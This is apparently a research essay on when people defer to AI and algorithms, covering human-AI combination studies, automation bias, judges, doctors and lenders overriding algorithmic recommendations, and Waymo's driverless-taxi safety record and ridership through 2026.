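Many people regard human review as a cautious middle course between leaving decisions to people and delegating them to AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by pooling 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

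People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments in which the AI was 73% accurate on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with AI. People with AI probably did better than the AI alone only on the birds because people who are good at a task can often tell when the AI is wrong, while those who are worse than the AI correct it in the wrong places.

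With the hotel reviews, human review also produced intermediate accuracy, keeping 14 of the 18 points that the AI could have added. Whether giving up the other 4 is cautious depends on what human review is for. These experiments measure average performance, but a hospital may want a doctor to catch a rare, absurd error that hardly affects the average. That is a good reason for review if doctors do catch such errors, but average performance doesn't show whether they do.

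The comparison is also slightly biased against the combination, because the higher of two measured scores is more likely to have benefited from chance. This matters when the two scores are close, but it is unlikely to explain a loss of 0.54 when the AI was clearly better.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. The October 2026 run covered 420 papers, and the initial search drew on earlier reviews of clinical medicine, education and software engineering. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 results came with a measure of the AI alone. The researchers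 themselves checked only about 30 papers at each step.

More capable AI has therefore not solved the problem, and may make it worse, since people will increasingly review systems that are better than they are. Many of the studies probably used models weaker than today's because they had to be peer-reviewed.

Trials of AI assistance can also mislead an institution deciding whether to delegate. If a hospital had tested Agarwal's algorithm only as an aid to radiologists, it would have found no benefit and might have dropped a system that read X-rays better than most of its staff. A trial needs a third group, in which the AI decides alone, to measure its advantage.

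In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 results, people and AI did better when they handled separate parts of a task, though those studies may differ from the others in other ways. Only three experiments in the 2024 collection divided the work in advance.

### Following AI when it is wrong

People can also rely too much on AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. More experienced radiologists were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell sharply.

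Radiologists can show this automation bias and still give AI too little weight overall, as Agarwal found. Agarwal and colleagues estimated an average weight across all cases, including the many in which the AI was right, while Dratsch and colleagues looked at what happened when it was wrong, where following it can lead to serious mistakes.

A sharp fall in people's accuracy when the AI's suggestions are wrong doesn't prove that they rely on AI too much. Suppose an AI reads 95 of 100 scans correctly and a doctor working alone reads 80 correctly. A doctor who always follows the AI gets 95 right, even though she repeats all five of its mistakes. Experiments that include many wrong suggestions exaggerate the harm from following a good system. They are more useful for showing how little human review protects against the system's mistakes.

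A better AI can also make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters given a high-quality AI evaluated résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters given a deliberately imperfect one. Athey and colleagues' model predicts this loss of effort. An institution therefore cannot assume that its reviewers will be as alert with an excellent system as they were during trials of a mediocre one.

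### Experts, novices and one explanation for both

Overconfidence could explain why experts delegate too little, since people who overrate their own judgment should ignore good advice. It should not make novices accept bad advice, so if they delegate too much, the reason may be that they cannot judge the advice.

Overconfidence could still explain why people reject correct AI advice, and underconfidence why they follow wrong advice. Caplin and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the more confident participants did relatively worse when the AI was right and the less confident ones did relatively worse when it was wrong. But about four in five participants were overconfident at the study's task, guessing people's ages, so underconfidence may be a common problem only in tasks that feel harder.

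The division between experts and novices does not fit the experiments well either. Caplin's and He's participants were ordinary people online, and most of Caplin's would have done better to copy the AI. Dratsch's participants were radiologists, and they followed false suggestions. Zell and colleagues' results suggest that how hard a task feels may be a better explanation. People without training may rely too much on their own judgment when a task looks easy, like guessing ages or driving, and too little when it looks hard, like reading a scan.

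People can also over-delegate when they have no opinion of their own to be confident about. A tenant who asks a chatbot about an eviction notice often has no other answer to compare with its reply, so their reliance depends on how believable the reply seems. In the earlier model, a more believable reply raises *w* but does not change *s*. A fluent, confident reply can raise *w* without being more accurate. Knowing their own limits better would not protect this tenant, and might make them more willing to accept the reply.

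For people who have their own view, training may help more than warnings. Caplin and colleagues cite studies in which training improved calibration, sometimes in less than an hour. Showing people their own error rate next to the AI's would probably also help. The radiologists in Agarwal's study learned how the algorithm had compared with other radiologists in earlier research, but anyone can dismiss that comparison by assuming the other radiologists were worse.

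## Court, hospital and lending records of professionals overruling algorithms

Judges, doctors and loan officers leave records when they overrule algorithms in decisions that change people's lives. It is hard to tell from these records how much better an algorithm must be before professionals defer to it, because a professional's decision often determines whether anyone finds out if it was right.

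### Outcomes nobody sees

Court records show whether defendants released before trial returned for their court dates, but not whether jailed defendants would have done so. Similarly, hospitals have test results only for the patients their doctors chose to test, and lenders have repayment records only for the loans they made.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 10 of those released miss court or commit another crime. An algorithm would also have released 80, including 70 of the people the judge released, 5 of whom got into trouble. Nobody knows what the algorithm's other 10 would have done, because the judge jailed them. The algorithm's total could be anywhere from 5, half the judge's, to 15. A researcher could assume that the 10 would have behaved like released defendants with the same scores, but that assumes the judge saw nothing in them that the algorithm missed, which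 is the question at issue.

Chance assignment of cases makes it easier to compare judges with an algorithm. Many courts give each defendant to whichever judge is on duty, so over time a lenient judge and a strict one see much the same mix of people. Suppose the lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and 14 of those released get into trouble, while the strict judge releases 80 of 100 and 10 get into trouble. The outcomes of the lenient judge's 90 are all known, so we can work out what would have happened if the algorithm had jailed the 10 it rated riskiest. If 7 of those 10 were among the people who got into trouble, the remaining 80 would include 7 who did, compared with 10 among the strict judge's 80.

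This comparison doesn't require guessing how anyone in jail would have behaved if released. It also separates skill from leniency, because both groups have the same number of releases. But it tests the algorithm working with the lenient judge, who had already picked the first 10 people to jail.

### Bail

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used the chance assignment of cases to judges to test an algorithm on bail decisions in New York City. In one simulation, letting the algorithm choose whom to jail cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same share of defendants in jail, or cut the share in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Violent crime also fell, and the gains were possible while reducing racial disparities.

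A 24.7% cut makes the algorithm about 1.3 times as safe as the judges, far less than the four to five times that Liu's survey respondents seemed to want from self-driving cars. The 24.7% is also the upper end of a simulation that assumes every recommendation takes effect. The researchers built the algorithm from past cases and New York's judges never saw it, so the study shows what courts might gain by delegating but not how judges would have treated the advice.

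In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who did get advice. A large mid-Atlantic city gives its bail judges a report on each defendant with two risk scores from 1 to 6, calculated from facts such as age and prior convictions. The report recommends jail for the roughly 16% of defendants with the highest score for new crime, and release for everyone else. Judges may override it for any reason. In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, the city's 62 judges rejected 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to jail, or 18% overall.

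To evaluate those overrides, the researchers had to estimate how all defendants below a given risk score would have behaved if released. Some judges released nearly all such defendants, and the researchers extrapolated the trend across judges to a release rate of 100%. If cases had not been assigned to judges by chance, the researchers could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

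The study found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. At the judges' own release rates, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. The average misconduct rate was about 16%, so following the algorithm would have prevented roughly 15% of misconduct. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by picking their overrides at random.

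Judges followed 82% of the recommendations, but that is weak evidence of deference because most defendants in this city are released whatever the algorithm recommends. At the threshold where the recommendation switches from release to jail, the release rate dropped by almost 14 points. It would have dropped from 100% to zero if judges had delegated the decision. By that measure, the recommendation determined the outcome in about one in seven cases near the threshold.

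### Sentencing and the goals an algorithm leaves out

In the early 2000s Virginia began scoring people convicted of nonviolent felonies so that courts could divert those with low scores from prison and jail. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that the scores influenced judges. People whose scores were just low enough for a diversion recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than people who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion. Incarceration did not fall overall, because harsher treatment of people with high scores offset the leniency. The study also found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

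Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more, so the scoring system rates them as high risk, while judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that if judges had always followed the system, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 points relative to older defendants. The actual rise was 4 points. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report that strict compliance would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences.

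A judge who gives a 19-year-old a lighter sentence may accept that the risk of reoffending is high and still think a teenager deserves less punishment. A more accurate prediction would not change that judge's mind. Asking how much better the algorithm must be is the wrong question in such a case, because the judge is deciding what punishment is deserved and the algorithm was designed only to predict risk.

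Stevenson and Doleac suspect that the same reluctance affects bail. If so, studies like Kleinberg's overstate how many mistakes judges make. Their suspicion is reasonable for New York, but the evidence from the mid-Atlantic city counts against it. The law there tells bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also got similar results when they looked separately at defendants of different ages and races, and when they counted only violent crimes or only missed court dates. Judges can still have goals that the law forbids, but these checks make hidden goals a weaker defense of bail judges than of sentencing judges.

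### Who gets the blame

Many of the Virginia judges whom Stevenson and Doleac interviewed said that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for them than locking up someone who would have been harmless. A recommendation to release can therefore protect them from blame. Albright compared bail cases with and without algorithmic recommendations and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. She argues that the recommendation reduces the consequences of a mistake for the judge.

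Virginia's separate score for sex offenders fits this too. The only change it authorized was longer sentences for people with high scores, yet sentences became shorter on average. Stevenson and Doleac speculate that low scores may have protected judges who wanted to be lenient.

If this is right, an algorithm can gain authority without becoming more accurate, as long as some of the blame falls on it. The same motive could also work the other way, because a judge who releases someone against a recommendation to jail is more exposed to blame than if there had been no algorithm.

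### Doctors

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, applied similar reasoning to emergency doctors' decisions about which patients to test for a heart attack. They trained a model to predict each patient's risk and compared its predictions with the doctors' choices. They judged whether a test had been worthwhile by its result, and followed what happened to patients who were not tested. Some shifts test more patients than others, and patients have little control over which shift treats them, so the researchers could compare shifts as the bail studies compared lenient and strict judges.

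Doctors tested patients whose risk was predictably low and who gained nothing from the test, and they sent home others whose risk was predictably high, some of whom went on to have heart attacks or die. The money hospitals earn from tests could explain the overtesting, but not why the same doctors missed patients who needed a test. Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue that doctors use too simple a picture of risk and give too much weight to striking symptoms such as chest pain.

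These doctors did not see the model's predictions, so they were not overriding them. Departing from a written guideline is closer to an override, because a guideline is a simple algorithm that the doctor knows about. Angelova and colleagues cite research by Abaluck and others on guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Measurable differences between patients did not justify most departures, and many doctors did no better than if they had departed at random.

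They also cite contrary evidence from Finkelstein and others, who found that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medicines. People with medical knowledge who will take the pills themselves have a strong reason to choose well, so they may know something that the guidelines leave out. They may also be overconfident, and we can't tell which explanation is right from this pattern alone.

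### Lenders and hiring managers

In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) describe an American car lender that randomly assigned loan applications either to human underwriters, who decide whether to lend and on what terms, or to an algorithm that made those decisions alone. They found that among 140,000 randomly assigned applications, the algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% fewer defaults. Nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have repaid, but the lender could still compare the results because the underwriters and the algorithm received applications from the same pool.

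The humans and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The humans did much worse on risky and complicated ones, while the algorithm's performance hardly changed. This fits poorly with the common view that machines should take the routine cases and leave the difficult ones to people. But these loans were difficult because they involved many interacting numbers, which is different from being unusual in a way the data do not capture.

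According to an early draft of the study, *Human vs. Machine* (2020), the algorithm received half of all applications from its launch at the end of 2012, before the lender could have known how the algorithm's loans would turn out. Its share grew as managers became confident in it. Unlike the algorithm, the underwriters had a reason to price loans too cheaply, because they earned commission and had to outbid other lenders.

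*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Loan officers made its decisions from 2016 to 2020 and an AI system made them alone from 2021, but in mid-2023 the company brought officers back to make the final decisions using the AI's recommendations. It did so because the AI was rejecting too many applications for the company to grow, not because of complaints about the AI's accuracy. Regulators had capped interest rates, so the company could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover their defaults.

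The officers often used their new authority to overrule the AI, which had recommended rejecting 61% of the loans they approved in 2024. On average, their decisions earned less than the AI's recommendations would have, by about 0.5% of the amount lent, but they did better on 52% of loans. The result covers only approved loans, so it leaves out any good borrowers the officers turned away and any bad ones they rightly refused.

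Hiring offers a comparison in which each decision has lower stakes. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied firms that introduced a test to rank applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often overruled the test hired workers who left sooner. How long someone stays is only one thing a manager wants, but a manager who was good at judging applicants should have been able to match the test on it.

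### How far ahead, and how much authority

| Setting | Algorithm's measured advantage | Authority it received |
|---|---|---|
| Bail, New York (Kleinberg and colleagues) | Up to 24.7% less crime at the same jailing rate | None, since the researchers built it for the study |
| Bail, mid-Atlantic city (Angelova and colleagues) | About 15% less misconduct at the same release rate | Recommendation only, which judges rejected in 18% of cases |
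| Car loans (Jansen and colleagues) | 6.8% fewer defaults and 10.2% more profit | Decided half of applications alone, and later more |
| Small-business loans in China (Chen and colleagues) | Profit higher by about 0.5% of the amount lent | Decided alone until mid-2023, then only recommended |

The car lender's algorithm got the most authority even though it reduced errors less than either bail algorithm. One reason is that the lender's managers could take decisions away from the underwriters and keep the extra profit. In the courts, the law leaves the final decision to a judge, and the people who would benefit from fewer mistakes, such as defendants and crime victims, have no say in how much the judge relies on the score. Khoei points out that lenders vary widely in how much underwriting they automate, despite evidence that automation is profitable. So even a profit motive does not produce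 one threshold for delegation across the industry.

The records therefore do not show how much better an algorithm must be before professionals defer to it. The mid-Atlantic judges kept overriding an algorithm whose decisions would have led to 15% less misconduct, so either they required an advantage of more than 15% or they did not believe the algorithm was better.

The second explanation seems more likely, because nobody had measured the advantage when the judges were making these decisions. In the model described earlier, a judge with no attachment to control and no special dislike of machine errors would still reject an algorithm with a 15% advantage if they thought they made 16% fewer mistakes than their average colleague, which takes only modest self-confidence.

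Experience does little to correct that belief, because judges, like researchers, don't see all the outcomes. A judge who jails a harmless defendant never finds out, and can go on thinking that jail prevented a crime. A doctor who sends a patient home may not hear about the heart attack, and a loan officer does not see the rejected applicant repay another lender. Angelova and colleagues found that the judges who beat the algorithm had about as many years of experience as those who did not.

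Court algorithms also have limited room to get further ahead of judges. Stevenson and Doleac's own model for predicting reoffending in Virginia explained less than 3% of the variation, even under ideal conditions. A court that waited for an algorithm with 75% fewer errors than judges would probably never get one, whereas a driverless car can reach that level because most crashes are avoidable.

### Overrides that help

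Professionals most often defend overriding an algorithm by saying they know things it does not, and some do. The bail report includes details that the score ignores, such as the full charges, homelessness or signs of mental illness. In a survey by Angelova and colleagues, the judges who beat the algorithm said they gave weight to mental health, drug use and the defendant's ability to pay. The judges who did worse put far more weight on demographic facts such as race. They also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which predict little, and jailed more low-risk people after a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

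These judges usually made their decisions from the report, before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes. They had little chance to learn anything from meeting the defendant, so judges in courts with longer hearings might add more.

The results from lending are more encouraging. The Chinese loan officers met each applicant for about 30 minutes. Chen and colleagues found that the officers added more profit when their notes drew on information that is hard to put into a database, such as family support or an explanation for a lawsuit. They lost money when they had personal ties to the borrower, were behind on their targets or were tired. In July 2024 the company began explicitly counting defaults in the officers' evaluations. After that, hard-to-record information added more value and most conflicts of interest did less damage, but complexity and fatigue did more damage.

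In *Machine + Man* (2019), Costello, Down and Mehta worked with a company that supplies credit scores to firms that sell to customers on credit, and gave a random half of the firms a slider for adjusting the machine's score. According to Chen and colleagues, the firms with the slider reduced their credit risk more. In a field experiment by Tian Lu, described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made fairer and more accurate decisions when encouraged to question an AI's recommendations. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) studied a large European savings bank and found no support for the worry that bankers given the final say over AI investment advice would override it badly.

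Lenders get feedback on their mistakes that bail judges mostly do not. A bad loan shows up as a loss within months or years and can be traced to the officer who made it. That may be why discretion does better in the lending studies, although lenders see outcomes only for the loans they made, and the lending and bail studies differ in many other ways. A useful experiment would test whether judges improve when a court regularly shows them what happened to the defendants they released against the algorithm's advice.

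Fairness is another reason to override algorithms, but the evidence on it is mixed. In the Virginia courts where the scores influenced judges most, racial disparities grew, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient with white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same high score. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from an American online lender whose algorithm ignored race and sex, as the law requires. Loans to men and to Black borrowers earned less than loans to others, which suggests that the lender held those groups to a lower standard. If so, a loan officer who overrode the algorithm to help Black applicants would have added to the bias.

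The 10% of bail judges who beat the algorithm were both more accurate and fairer than it. The obvious policy is to let only these judges override it, but they are hard to identify. They override about as often as the other judges, for defendants who look similar on paper, and their politics are similar. They are much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but a court could hardly grant override authority on that basis.

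Judges' results do not reliably identify the best judges either. The average judge in the study handled about 600 cases in three and a half years and released about 500 people. With a misconduct rate near 16%, chance alone would typically shift that judge's measured rate by about 1.6 points, and the average gap between judges and the algorithm was only 2.4 points. Angelova and colleagues say their estimates are too imprecise to rate individual judges, and they suggest teaching judges what the best ones consider, such as whether a defendant can afford the bail. A court could also restrict overrides to reasons of that kind without knowing who its best judges are.

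## Self-driving taxis: safety record and use

A crash leaves evidence whether a person or a computer was driving, whereas courts and lenders learn only some of the outcomes of their decisions. Self-driving taxis are also the only high-stakes use of AI with a large public record of a system acting alone. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. About 92 million of those miles were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles and the rest in Austin and Atlanta.

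### Crashes through June 2026

Over that distance, Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or worse where human drivers would have had 58, a 95% reduction. They had about 183 crashes with any injury where human drivers would have had 1,024, an 82% reduction.

| Type of crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Times as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 0.21 | 0.01 | About 20 |
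| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 5.6 |
| Airbag fires in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 5.5 |
| Airbag fires in the car itself | 1.06 | 0.05 | 22 |

The last row is the most useful for passengers, because a car's own airbags deploy in the crashes most likely to hurt the people inside. Waymo's cars also had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists, so there is no sign of the shift of risk to cyclists that Bonnefon imagined.

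Waymo's advantage varies by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, nearly half of their total injury crashes, compared with the 169 that human drivers would have had. These figures include crashes caused by other drivers, and a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. The 82% advantage may therefore be hard to improve much while most other drivers are human.

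### How Waymo builds the comparison

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must file with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It calculates human crash rates from police crash records and state estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, for passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. It weights the human rate in each area by how much its own cars drive there. For example, if humans have 4 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 1 in the suburbs, and Waymo does three quarters of its driving downtown and the rest in the suburbs, the human benchmark is 3.25. This is true even if most human driving is in the suburbs.

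The biggest assumption is about how many human crashes go unreported. NHTSA estimates that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate by nearly half to compensate. Without this correction, the comparison would show Waymo's cars having about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, making them 3.8 times as safe instead of 5.6. Some correction is clearly right, since Waymo has to report even minor contact, but the company acknowledges that the national estimate may not fit its cities. It makes no such correction for serious injuries.

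The serious injury figure has a different weakness. It rests on about three crashes, and chance alone could easily have made that one or eight. If the human rate is exactly right, the data are consistent with a car about 7 to 90 times as safe as human drivers, compared with about 4.8 to 6.5 times for injuries of any kind. Waymo also relies on police reports to decide which crashes were serious, and marks a crash "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Three more serious crashes among the unknowns would cut the advantage from twenty times to ten.

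The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles, and covers little driving in snow, because none of the five areas gets much. It also can't adjust for the time of day, because the states publish only annual averages of miles driven. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the benchmark is too low if Waymo's cars drive a larger share of their miles at night than human drivers do, and too high if they drive a smaller share.

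Waymo chose the measures and did the calculations, and it has a lot to gain from the result. But outsiders can check much of the work, because the law requires Waymo to report its crashes, the company lets anyone download the data, and its researchers published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. In Waymo's June post *From the road* (2026), Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute said that the consistency of the results across locations supports the conclusions, though Waymo presumably chose which expert to quote.

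The reinsurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% against human drivers in the newest cars, so Waymo's advantage is not just due to the age of the cars. Waymo was a partner in this research too, so a replication by researchers who built their own benchmark would be more convincing than either study.

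### Remote helpers and empty cars

Waymo's cars sometimes ask a person for help. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 such requests in California from July to September 2026, about 4 for every 100 rides or one every 200 miles. Waymo describes the helpers as giving the car more information about a confusing situation, so the driving is still delegated. But the safety record reflects the cars and their helpers together, so a company that copied the software without the helpers could not expect the same results.

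Empty cars are a bigger complication, because having nobody inside to injure lowers Waymo's injury rate. In the same quarter, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% the quarter before. Empty cars probably explain little of Waymo's advantage, since airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%.

Miles driven without a passenger matter more to a regulator, who cares about total crashes. At California's rate, a Waymo drives about 1.9 miles for each mile it carries someone. If passengers would otherwise have driven their own cars, Waymo trips lead to about 34 injury crashes for every 100 that private drivers would have had. That is a 66% reduction per trip, compared with 82% per mile. Human taxis also drive empty, so the per-mile figure is fairer when the alternative is an Uber.

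Waymo's cars have 18 injury crashes for every 100 that human drivers have over the same distance, so people would have to ride more than five miles by Waymo for every mile of human driving it replaced before injury crashes rose. Waymo understates its case when it argues that its cars could raise total crashes only if they raised total driving by more than 80%.

### What the record says about deaths

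Ten years ago, when Google's self-driving fleet had 55 cars, Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to prove that they cause fewer deaths than people. Americans had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles they drove in 2013. If *R* is the chance of driving one mile without a death, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is *R* multiplied by itself *n* times. At the human death rate, that chance falls to 5% when

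*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(*R*)

which is about 275 million miles. A fleet that drives that far without a death has therefore shown, with 95% confidence, that it is no deadlier than human drivers.

Kalra and Paddock found that estimating a death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. A fleet with a death rate 20% lower than human drivers' would need 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of proving it. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving before releasing them.

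Waymo had driven nearly 275 million miles by the end of June 2026, mostly as a taxi service. Hubbard counts another 33 million miles in California alone from July to September. Passengers and regulators had to accept the cars before anyone could collect this much evidence about deaths, so they could not have required it first.

The record still does not settle whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Waymo reports deaths only together with serious injuries, so at most about three of its crashes were fatal, excluding those marked unknown. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in the 271 million miles Waymo drove through June. Even if none of Waymo's crashes was fatal, its record would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's threshold.

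By the same reasoning, the threshold rises to about 435 million miles with one death and about 580 million with two. Waymo's method counts deaths that its cars did not cause, so it would count one in Dallas in August 2026, though Dallas is not yet among the five areas in Waymo's comparison. Police say that a car hit the man and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

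A large safety advantage takes far fewer miles to detect than a small one, so Waymo may not need as many miles as Kalra and Paddock's largest estimates. If Waymo's cars really have 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, they have a better than 85% chance of passing the test at 580 million miles. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in June, they would reach that total around the end of 2027, or sooner if the fleet grows.

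The evidence on deaths is still indirect. Serious injuries are down sharply, and Waymo's driving does not involve speeding, alcohol or distraction, which are leading causes of fatal crashes. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its system in place of each driver. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Waymo ran these simulations itself, but the results agree with the injury data.

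### Safe enough for the surveys

Waymo's cars have reached most of the safety levels that people asked for in surveys. The answers to Liu's survey implied that people wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. Measured by injuries, Waymo's cars are 5.6 times as safe, or 3.8 times without the correction for unreported crashes. Measured by serious injuries, they are well past the level Liu's respondents wanted, and far beyond the 22% reduction that the earlier model required for a passenger in a stranger's car.

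The University of Southern California (USC) surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County between February and May 2026. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 9% considered autonomous vehicles safe from crashes, the lowest rating for any kind of transport in the survey. Yet over the 67 million miles Waymo has driven in Los Angeles, its cars have had no crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 65% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers.

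People may not know the record, or they may not believe it. In the earlier model, either would mean a low *w*, the share of the claimed advantage that a person believes. The USC researchers suggest that people may also worry about how other drivers will react to the cars. Waymo's figures already include crashes that other drivers cause, but residents are unlikely to know that.

### Rides over time

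Waymo gave 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025 and 500,000 a week in late March 2026, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. It gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*).

Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) said the company was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026, and co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana repeated the target in February, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). On November 17, a spokesperson still put the number at "over half a million", according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company. Waymo had announced no new milestone since March.

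The slowdown also appears in data from California's regulator, from which Hubbard puts Waymo's rides in the state at 330,400 a week in April, 315,000 in June and about 288,000 in July and August. Rides then rose to a record of about 357,000 a week in September, 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% above April.

The largest Chinese service, Apollo Go, operates on a roughly similar scale. Baidu, the internet company that runs it, said it was giving more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in late October 2025. Waymo had reached that number about six months earlier.

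### Distrust or too few cars

Only 5% of the people in the USC survey had used a driverless taxi in the previous year, but only 28% had used an ordinary service such as Uber or Lyft. The 5% figure therefore doesn't show that everyone else was refusing an AI driver, since most of them had not used an ordinary service either. If everyone who rode in a driverless car also used ordinary services, nearly one in five users of those services had tried a driverless taxi.

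Many respondents may also have had no chance to try one. Waymo's coverage was still growing months after the survey. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes an October expansion that included Los Angeles, San Diego and the Bay Area. In Dallas, the company admitted nearly 150,000 riders from an interest list between February and August before opening the service to everyone, according to a later post in Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

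The number of cars also limited how many rides Waymo could give. Waymo had 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Half a million rides a week is about 18 a day for each car, and a million would have been about 36. In California, a Waymo drives about 8 miles for each ride, including miles without a passenger, so 36 rides would mean nearly 300 miles a day. At an average of 15 miles per hour in city traffic, that takes more than 19 hours, leaving little time to charge and clean the car. The target of a million rides a week was probably out of reach with that fleet even if every resident had trusted the cars.

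But a shortage of cars can't be the full explanation. From the second quarter to the third, Waymo drove 18% more miles in California but gave 3% fewer rides, and its cars drove 50% more miles with no ride assigned. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been preparing for new areas, or that Waymo was recovering from a pause in freeway driving. If the fleet did outgrow demand, Waymo had more cars than riders wanted at some times and places.

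Waymo's freeway pause shows how much practical matters affect ridership. The company took its cars off freeways for more than two months and began returning them at the end of July. Rides fell in May and June, stayed low in July and August, and rose 24% in September. The cars' safety record hardly changed over those months, so the swing has little to do with how safe people think the cars are. School holidays and travel could also explain part of it.

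Regulation limits robotaxi use in some places. Mawakana said Waymo can go from mapping a city to charging for rides in months, but it takes much longer where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis. California's regulator approved a large expansion only in mid-August, and Waymo said it would roll out the new areas gradually.

It is hard to tell how much price affects use. In Austin and Atlanta, Uber charges the same for a driverless car as for one with a driver, so price can't be the reason that passengers there decline a driverless car. Waymo may be charging less than its rides cost, and fewer people might ride if fares covered the full cost. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, but it also includes other businesses.

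Some riders have reasons unrelated to crashes to prefer a driverless car. In the USC survey, 23% rated driverless cars as safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17% for Uber or Lyft with a driver. Among women, the figures were 21% and 13%. A woman who feels safer without a stranger in the front seat might accept a driverless car that crashed at least as often as a human driver. In the model, this preference is a negative *k*.

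For these reasons, ridership is a poor measure of how much safer than human drivers driverless taxis must be before people accept them. Uber's records would be much better. The share of its passengers in Austin and Atlanta who decline a driverless car when the waiting time is the same would approximate the share of people who refuse a driver that is several times as safe.

### Whether riding changes minds

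Most riders will never have anything go wrong, which could lead them to trust the cars. At Waymo's crash rate, a passenger who took ten rides a week of average California length (4.25 miles) would be in an injury crash about once every 675 years.

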